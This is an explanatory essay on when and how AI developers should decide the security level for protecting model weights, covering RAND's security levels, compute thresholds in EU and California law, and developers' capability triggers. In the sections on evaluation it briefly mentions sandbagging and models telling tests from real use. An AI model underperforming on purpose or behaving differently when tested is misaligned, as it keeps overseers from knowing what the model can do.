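# Setting security requirements before knowing what a training run will produce

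## What must be decided about a model's security before its abilities are known?

Weight security is the protection of a trained AI model against theft and copying. A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts these numbers until the network performs well. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and for the largest models they fill terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies them can run and modify the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore keep the weights of their best models to themselves, and they have to decide how much money and inconvenience to accept to protect them.

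A developer chooses the building, machines and staff for a new model months before anyone can test what it can do, so it is hard to know how much security the model will need. Ordinary commercial protection is enough for a model that can write decent marketing copy, but one that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs far more.

### Why a stolen copy stays stolen

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a copy, the thief also needs only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the structure of the network before training begins. RAND priced the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token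 is about three quarters of a word). It considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might even work out the architecture from the weights.

A developer cannot control a stolen copy of its model. On its own servers, it can watch for misuse, close accounts and correct faults. It can also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who holds the weights can undo this with a little more training. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, give some idea of what would follow a theft. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can always publish a secret model later but can never take a published one back. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, hosting sites can delete their copies, which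 hinders casual users. But anyone who has stored a copy can post it again. Thieves would also lack the reputation and customers that give a company reasons to be careful.

Large models are somewhat harder to misuse. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, observes that they are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal take-down requests more useful. Such requests help against a criminal who rents machines but do little against a government that owns them.

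RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best in the world at the time, and arguably a second. The sources it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of deliberate theft as of December 2025. Neither count can include thefts that nobody noticed, and RAND warns that most advanced intrusions go on for years before the victim discovers them.

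Security has to be in place before a model is stolen, because later improvements do nothing about the stolen copy.

### From pre-training to release

A training run is one continuous process of training a model, from the start to a finished set of weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces the base model. During the run, the developer saves copies of the current weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure does not destroy the work. Each checkpoint is a working model, though weaker than the finished one, and a thief can steal it like any other file.

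Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. Developers fine-tune it by training it further on selected examples, and use reinforcement learning to reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. They usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or several attempts at a task without changing its weights. Release can mean using the model inside the company, giving customers access through an interface, or publishing the weights.

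According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from making models larger. A developer that has only a base model therefore probably knows less about the finished product than it would have a few years ago.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers and policymakers mostly use a scale from the 2024 RAND report to compare degrees of protection. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and RAND defines each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should be likely to stop.

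| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs: hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they give top priority |

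SL4 and SL5 involve some of the same attackers but differ in how much effort those attackers make. SL4 concerns the kind of operation that a leading state can mount more than 100 times a year, while SL5 concerns the few operations for which it assembles a dedicated team.

RAND attached a list of protective measures to each level. It collected 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-in, and asked experts to score how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It generally placed a measure against a given method in the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly use that method. The lists are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything in SL1 to SL3. They call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

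RAND offers these lists as guidance, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and accepts that an organisation may reach the same goal by somewhat different means. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the scheme from weights to research know-how and also describes itself as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". It renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 to keep the two scales distinct. The separate *SL5 Standard for AI Security* does set a standard, but only for the top level. The RAND report therefore provides no official test for a developer's claim to be "at SL3".

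The experts behind the lists largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A developer choosing a level is therefore unsure how well it would protect the model, as well as what the model will be able to do.

Thiergart (2025), the co-lead of a task force on SL5, guessed in the conference talk *Security* that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. This was an informal estimate from May 2025, since companies do not publish their security levels. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

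### One training run, five decision points

A hypothetical company whose systems meet SL3 wants to train a model using ten times as much computing power as its last one. It must choose between staying at SL3 and moving to SL4.

In January, when the company is planning the training run, it knows its budget, the number of chips it can get, roughly how much data it has, and how its previous model scored on tests. It can only guess what ten times the computing power will produce. The result might be a somewhat better programmer, or a model that gives real help to a weapons maker. All the security options are still open, but some are about to close because the company is signing for a data centre. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary hardware or software assurances at the critical points. It wants, for example, a limit built into the hardware on how fast data can leave the system that stores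 the weights, so that copying terabytes would take a thief a long time. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. If the company orders a building and machines without these features, it cannot add them later with a software update.

Some security measures take years to put in place, so a developer that waits for test results before starting may be unable to reach the security level it needs in time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may one day need the highest levels to plan their buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks now.

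When the training run launches in September, the model's design, the mix of data and the planned amount of computing are settled. The company may have a forecast of how well the model will predict text, but not a reliable list of what it will be able to do. The machines, the network and the team are in place, and moving to different hardware would mean stopping the run and leaving very expensive chips idle. The company can still change who has access, how many people must approve a sensitive action, and what the system logs. RAND's experts disagreed about access, with some insisting that at most a few dozen people should be able to reach the weights and others thinking such a cut neither necessary nor feasible.

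By late October, midway through pre-training, the company has a record of the model's errors so far and can run ability tests on a checkpoint. It still has to guess what the rest of pre-training, and then post-training, will add. If the results are alarming, it can pause, restrict access and delete spare checkpoints within days, but it cannot undo the exposure of the past two months. For example, researchers may have copied an early checkpoint to a less secure machine for their experiments. Such copies are one of RAND's 38 attack routes, and a single one is enough to defeat an otherwise well-guarded system.

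When pre-training ends in December, the company has a base model, its final error rate and a full set of test scores. These results are hard to interpret because a base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, customer access through an interface, and copies that run on another organisation's premises. In December the weights move from the training setting to the research setting, and many more people want to work with them. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that staff reach the weights only through a restricted interface that makes copying difficult. If the post-training team has built its tools around direct access, the company cannot switch quickly without halting the team's work. A thief could also take the base model and do the post-training elsewhere.

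When post-training ends in March, the company can test the finished model. It then knows far more than it did in January, but not everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Even with finished models to test, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they released them with extra safeguards.

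If the tests now indicate that the model needs SL4, the company can delay the release and add monitoring and filters fairly quickly. But these steps don't protect the weights, which have been in an SL3 system since pre-training. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a 2023 proposal from an organisation that tests AI models, makes the same distinction. In its example of a model that could help with biological weapons, the developer needs monitoring before deploying the model, but needs strong information security before building it. METR recommends that a developer without that security protect the weights as well as it can and build no more such models until its security is strong enough.

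In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 RAND report, proposes that the US government build small, highly secure data centres that could serve as "emergency" facilities for models that turn out after training to need them. This remains a proposal, and Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against the most capable states.

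### Two ways to be wrong

At all five points the company is choosing under uncertainty, and it can err in two directions. It over-secures the model if it pays for SL4 and the model proves to need only SL3, and it under-secures the model if it stays at SL3 and the model proves to need SL4. Both terms compare the model's protection with what its abilities warrant, so a company can under-secure a dangerous model even if no one ever tries to steal it.

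Deciding which security level a model's abilities warrant requires judgement, because RAND deliberately does not match abilities to levels. Two developers could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model was under-secured.

The errors also have different consequences. Over-securing a model costs money and slows people down. RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and Thiergart considers the strict separation of information usual in secret government programmes prohibitively costly for AI companies. The company can relax its rules once it knows that the model is harmless, but it cannot recover the lost months. Under-securing may do no harm, or it may give someone else permanent possession of a dangerous model.

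RAND suggests that developers could apply its security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has yet assessed. This somewhat favors too much security over too little, but developers would still need a way to decide which models are "potentially risky". A developer that treats every model as an emergency will soon have trouble persuading anyone to accept the restrictions. METR had the same concern about testing, where it wanted early warnings without constant false alarms.

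Developers have four tools for reducing the guesswork. A trigger is a condition fixed in advance, such as an amount of computing power or a test result, that calls for new tests or a higher security level once a model meets it. Forecasts use the record of earlier and smaller models to estimate what a planned run will produce, and they are the only tool of the four that can do this before training starts. Testing checkpoints during the run replaces part of the forecast with measurement. A safety buffer is the gap a developer keeps between a model's measured ability and the capability threshold, the described level of dangerous ability at which the developer requires stronger protection. With a buffer, the invented company would move to SL4 while its model still tested somewhat below that threshold, to allow for later growth and for anything the tests had missed.

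## Can the amount of training compute decide how well a model must be protected?

The easiest trigger to apply in advance is an amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A developer must decide roughly how much compute it will use before it orders chips or signs for a data centre, so it knows this number in January, when all its security options are still open. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. If the link were strong enough, a developer could adopt a rule such as "above this many operations, move to SL4".

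### Estimating compute before a run

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute (C) from the number of parameters (N, in practice the weights) and the number of tokens in the training data (D). The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The network multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. A second pass then runs backwards through the network to work out how each weight should change, which takes about four more.

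Suppose the hypothetical company plans to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens of data. The estimate counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, and the rest do no arithmetic for that token. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, for models that use every weight on every token. It also accepts a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. An H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes 50% of the peak in its example. At that rate, 50,000 H100s would take about 45 days to complete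 the company's run.

Neither method is exact. The Commission asks only that a developer's best estimate be accurate to within 30%, partly because developers may have to make it before training is complete. For the company, that range runs from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 12.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

### What the EU and California count

Two laws base duties on the amount of compute used in training. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models and therefore to carry "systemic risk", as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The text of the law is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

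Pre-training the company's planned model would take almost ten times the EU's compute threshold but 4% less than California's threshold of 10^26. SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification toward the total. If post-training uses another 10%, the total reaches 1.056 × 10^26, and the model crosses California's threshold between December and March, long after the company chose its building and machines. SB 53 covers anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, so the January estimate should include post-training.

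The two totals can differ for the same model. The Commission's rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, with some exceptions. SB 53's counting rule is much briefer.

| Compute spent on | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
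| Training a larger model whose outputs teach the new one | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Training helper models, such as those that score outputs | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Need not count | Not mentioned |

The rule on discarded data can greatly increase the compute a developer must report. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and it must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, and training on it takes about six. If the samples are equally long and the same model writes them, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. A developer that applied 6ND only to the tokens it trained on would report less than a quarter of the 260-unit total.

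The exception for larger "teacher" models lets a company use a very large model to teach a small one (a technique called distillation) without counting the large model's training compute in the small one's total. The small model may then be far more capable than one would expect from its compute total.

### What the laws require for weight security

Neither law specifies a security level for models above its compute threshold. Article 55 of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. The developer has to work out how much protection is adequate.

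The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives more detail. Developers may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or show this by other means. A signatory must name the attackers that its security should stop, taking into account the model's current and expected abilities. It must then put suitable measures in place, and may phase them in as the model becomes more capable. It must also report how its measures compare with relevant guidance, and the code gives the RAND report as an example. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download.

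Under the code, developers therefore have to forecast a model's abilities, which they can't do from the compute figure alone. But the figure does start the process early. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the 10^25 threshold or the developer expects it to. The Commission's guidelines also require developers to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

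California's SB 53 imposes duties on weight security only on developers that cross the compute line and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. They must then follow the framework and not make materially false statements about doing so. SB 53 sets no minimum level of protection, so a company could publish a plan for SL2 or SL4, and the compute figure would not determine which was right.

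### Adjusting compute for better methods

Raw compute also doesn't reflect improvements in training methods. If engineers find a way to get the same performance from half the operations, some models that would have exceeded a fixed compute threshold a year earlier will fall below it. AI companies tried to account for these improvements by using effective compute.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2 of the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, called for a new full assessment when effective compute had increased fourfold since the last one. It defines a fourfold increase as a pre-trained model performing as well as the baseline model would have with four times as much training compute.

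Suppose the hypothetical company trains an intermediate model with 2.5 times the compute of its last one, using methods that are twice as efficient. Effective compute rises fivefold (2.5 × 2), so the model passes the fourfold trigger, though the increase in raw compute alone would not have been enough.

A developer cannot measure the factor of two directly. It has to train a series of models of increasing size with one fixed method and fit a curve of their performance on a test against compute. It then gives the new model the same test and uses the curve to estimate how much compute the fixed method would have needed to reach that score. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) suggested using loss on a test set, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. By 2025 it planned to use a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but called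 the measurement "an open research question" and expected to try several methods.

One likely reason effective compute is hard to estimate from loss is that loss falls very slowly as compute grows. For example, if loss were proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, a fourfold rise in compute would lower loss by 6.7%, and a fivefold rise would lower it by 7.7%. The company would have to measure that difference of one percentage point to know whether it had only just reached the trigger or cleared it comfortably. An error of 1% in the loss would produce an error of roughly 20% in effective compute.

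The result also depends on which tests the company uses and how it weights them. A new model might perform as if compute had increased eightfold on programming tests but only twofold on biology tests. If the company weights the two equally and takes the geometric mean, the combined increase is exactly fourfold. With slightly more weight on biology, it falls below fourfold and the model no longer needs a full assessment. The biology figure is presumably more relevant to a capability threshold about biological weapons, but a single combined number doesn't show it.

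Anthropic's definition also refers to a pre-trained model, so it leaves out whatever post-training adds. The company had no good measure of the gains from fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolds, so it also required a full assessment after six months' worth of these improvements.

Effective compute is also harder to know in advance than raw compute. In January the company knows that it will use 2.5 times as many operations, but it can only estimate the gain in efficiency, perhaps from small experiments, and it cannot measure the result until training is under way.

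### How often developers planned to retest

The early company frameworks used effective compute mainly to decide when to run tests. Testing for dangerous abilities takes time, and a model can keep improving during that time. If the gap between tests is too long, the model may pass a capability threshold before the next test.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in compute, including during a training run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set a longer one.

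| Framework | Rise in effective compute that calls for tests | Other occasions for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold | Every three months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than twofold | After a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google, 2024 | Sixfold (an aim) | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Fourfold | After six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements |

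Anthropic's second-generation policy dates from October 2024. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept the fourfold figure from 2023, but by then the calendar interval had doubled from three months to six.

These multiples lead to quite different amounts of testing. Suppose the company's big run uses ten times the compute of its last model with methods twice as efficient, so effective compute rises twentyfold. On OpenAI's interval the company would test four times, as the model passed twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold. It would test twice on Anthropic's interval and once on Google's. Google noted that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model only about 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the 6ND formula, because if a developer increases parameters and data equally, each has to grow by the square root of six, or about 2.4.

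A longer interval between tests needs a larger margin for error. In 2023, Anthropic paired its fourfold compute interval with a sixfold safety buffer, and Google promised tests that would give a warning at least one full interval before a model reached a dangerous level.

In all of these frameworks, a developer whose model passed a compute trigger had to run the tests and judge the results; passing the trigger did not by itself raise the security level. OpenAI promised to harden its security by the time a model reached "high" risk, and to prepare if it forecast that a model would reach that level. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would upgrade its security if it could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold.

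One of Anthropic's rules tied weight security directly to effective compute. Once a model required the company's ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would not train another model of comparable or greater ability, defined as at least 1x the earlier model's effective compute, until it had met that standard. ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies and most other non-state attackers. If a new model reached the compute threshold during pre-training, Anthropic would have to pause training until its security met the standard. A developer can apply this rule mid-run without repeating every test for dangerous abilities, but it needs an earlier model whose required security level it has already established.

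The companies' later frameworks give more space to written assessments. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI has added Safeguards Reports to its Capabilities Reports, which assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a series of Risk Reports. In its review *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the added transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

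The EU's code requires signatories to run light tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Signatories may define these points by training compute, but also by time, stage of development, user access or the amount of computing used to run the model, and they must justify their choices. They must also generally update their reports on their most capable models every six months, which catches some changes that a compute trigger would miss.

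### GPT-5 and the limits of counting compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed its predecessor, GPT-4.5, on many useful tasks, including programming and search. Yet it very likely took less compute to train, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. This is an estimate, because OpenAI has not published the figures. Earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much compute as the one before.

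Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training. Most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new ways to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would need $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Epoch AI describes the tenfold figure as rough because it is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

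If the hypothetical company could achieve the same reduction, its pre-training compute would fall from 9.6 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. With post-training at 1% of the original amount, the total would be about 1.06 × 10^25. The model would perform as well as the one it replaced, but its training compute would be far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

Suppose a developer had required SL4 for any model trained with at least as much compute as GPT-4.5. The rule would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, so the model that was better at programming would have had weaker protection. Basing the rule on effective compute might not have helped, at least as Anthropic defined it in 2025, because that measure applies to the pre-trained model and much of GPT-5's improvement came after pre-training. A trigger based on the calendar would have been more likely to cover GPT-5.

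Compute can also overstate how much protection a model needs. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, even though the compute used to train the largest models was growing fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat their competitors. A developer that set security by compute would have protected them more heavily than smaller models that were just as good.

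Epoch AI did not expect the GPT-5 pattern to last. It cites an estimate that the compute used for reasoning post-training could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then clearly raise the total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also warned that shortages of good data and training tasks could limit this growth.

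Even if total compute goes back to rising with each generation, it will be harder to predict. A developer fixes the size of the model and the amount of data before pre-training. In reinforcement learning, however, the model makes many attempts at each task, and the developer can continue for as long as the results keep improving. An estimate made in January then depends on a decision that the company may not make until the following spring.

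Which compute one counts also matters. Epoch AI's comparison covers only each model's final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all research computing, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if one counts the experiments. Much of what a company learns from those experiments ends up in the finished weights, so a thief benefits from it. The EU's rules reasonably leave out most of the compute used for experiments, because the experiments don't change the weights directly and would be hard to assign to one model.

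Training compute does not include inference compute, the computing power used when a model is run. Giving a model longer to reason, or several attempts at a problem, can bring out abilities that a quick test would miss. Researchers sometimes express gains made after training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match them. This matters for weight security because thieves can pay for the extra inference compute themselves. The EU's code partly accounts for this by listing a rise in inference compute among the reasons to update a model's report.

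### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute triggers can accept nearly all of this. They reply that compute is only needed to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that developers' and regulators' tests and judgement can then be used to decide how much protection each one needs. A first filter can be crude as long as it misses few dangerous models and doesn't burden too many developers.

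SB 53 shows why such a filter appeals to lawmakers. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Raw compute does well on all three. Developers cannot run an ability test until they have a model, and effective compute depends on private data and the developer's choice of benchmarks.

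The filter also spares many developers from running expensive weapons tests just to find out whether the rules for systemic risk apply. The Commission estimated that eight widely used models, each with very roughly a billion parameters, took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Even the highest figure is only about one-fifteenth of the EU's threshold.

The AI Act allows its compute threshold to be corrected in both directions. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. SB 53 has no comparable way to cover an individual model below its threshold. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and could need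 further legislation.

The reply is convincing for deciding which models to test, provided the line is low enough. A line well below both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have caught both, even though GPT-5, the better model, used less compute. A line between them would have missed GPT-5. A low line leads to some unnecessary testing, but that costs much less than moving a harmless model to SL4. As methods improve, though, developers can reach the same ability with less compute, so regulators have to keep lowering the line or accept that it will miss more models.

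Training compute is a less convincing basis for choosing between SL3 and SL4. That choice requires an estimate of what a thief could do with the model, and two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in this. For the hypothetical company, 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP is a good reason to start forecasting in January, schedule tests during the run and avoid committing to a building that rules out SL4, but the company cannot determine from that figure whether SL4 will be necessary.

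## Should protection follow a model's tested abilities or its rank among other models?

A model's training compute can show that it deserves a closer look, but the choice between SL3 and SL4 depends on what a thief could do with the model. Developers have therefore based their security rules mainly on capability triggers, which require stronger protection once a model has a specified dangerous ability. RAND did not match abilities to security levels, so each developer has had to do so itself. Some also use frontier-relative triggers, which set protection by comparing a model with other companies' models or with models anyone can download.

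### How a capability trigger works

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who might use an AI system to cause harm and how. In one threat model from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), terrorists carry out more attacks with known biological or chemical agents because AI has made the agents easier to produce. The framework covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

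Next, the developer describes the ability that would make this harm more likely. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known threats. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment.

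Judging whether a model gives "meaningful help" requires a baseline, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because models improve in small steps. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by 30% over the previous one, and the threshold is a doubling. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will never find that one reaches the threshold, even though the third model more than doubles the chance of success from the starting point (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 is about 2.2). Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, and Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI.

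The developer then needs tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI begins with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that it has. Its biological weapons tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI can follow the automated tests with slower studies, such as laboratory trials or experts trying to get dangerous help from the model. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds, because an attacker might get past the refusals and build scaffolds too.

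OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. A low score may mean that the model is weak, that the testers failed to bring out its abilities, or that it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A high score can also mislead. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with EU and Californian law, notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability but cannot establish that a model has it. A group of senior staff therefore weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

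### What security each ability calls for

The last step is to attach a security requirement to each threshold. The table shows three developers' rules, taken from version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework (April 2026), version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026), and OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company said in August 2026 it would revise.

| Developer | Ability | Security for the weights |
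|---|---|---|
| Google | Gives enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation to cause severe harm | SL2+ |
| Google | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 |
| Google | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4, across the whole field |
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Own plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft |
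| Anthropic | Can replace scarce experts in developing new chemical or biological weapons | Own plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Own plan: ambitious security research and close internal monitoring. Industry: roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI | High ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's "High" controls, with no RAND level |
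| OpenAI | Critical ability in any of these | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a standard |

Google adopts the goals behind RAND's levels but not RAND's lists of measures. Its level 2+ starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Example measures are background checks, simulated attacks and a team that looks for insider threats. The security requirement applies even if Google only wants to keep developing the model, whereas its safeguards against misuse by customers apply only if it releases the model externally.

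The security level depends on who would use a stolen model as well as how much harm it could do. Google recommends only level 2+ for a model that could help with biological weapons, partly because the people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it. Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its ASL-3 standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. Its biological threat model involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought these people were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's refusals, than through theft.

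Both arguments have the same weak point, which is that the thief and the weapons maker need not be the same person. A skilled group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, giving the model to people who could never have broken into Google. Google warns that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging.

Anthropic recommends that the industry meet roughly SL4 for two of its thresholds, but it will not promise to meet that level on its own because it fears that less careful competitors would then set the pace of AI development. It has stopped writing lists of required controls for future models, which it found too rigid. Instead, it asks for a strong argument that risks are low, and for automated AI research this argument must cover theft by groups backed by the most capable states. "Roughly SL4" looks low for a model that could automate AI research, because such a model would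 be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop.

OpenAI's High controls include strictly limited access, several layers of defence, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. They follow general information-security standards such as ISO 27001. OpenAI says the controls protect against external and internal adversaries but does not specify how capable those adversaries are, so outsiders cannot place the controls on RAND's scale.

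These differences make it hard to infer a security level from an ability. The hypothetical company might expect its new model to give novices real help with known biological weapons but not to automate AI research. Staying at SL3 would be more than enough under Google's table. The company would need something like ASL-3 under Anthropic's, which protects against most attackers who do not work for a state, and a set of controls with no RAND equivalent under OpenAI's.

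### Why the result comes late

In January the company has no new model to test. It knows from the thresholds which abilities would require SL4, and therefore what to forecast, but not whether the model will have those abilities.

Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release, and usually checks later versions after a round of post-training. It may also test checkpoints during development. On the company's timetable, a test after post-training happens in March, six months after the training run began and about three months after the post-training team started working with the base model. Google also says it may decide on specific measures only when a model reaches a threshold. This lets it respond to current threats, but leaves little time to install anything that takes years to build.

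OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that after a few days of test results, the company concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI began introducing stricter controls, including better protection and encryption of the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Some of Astra's development had therefore happened under weaker controls than the company now wanted.

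Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

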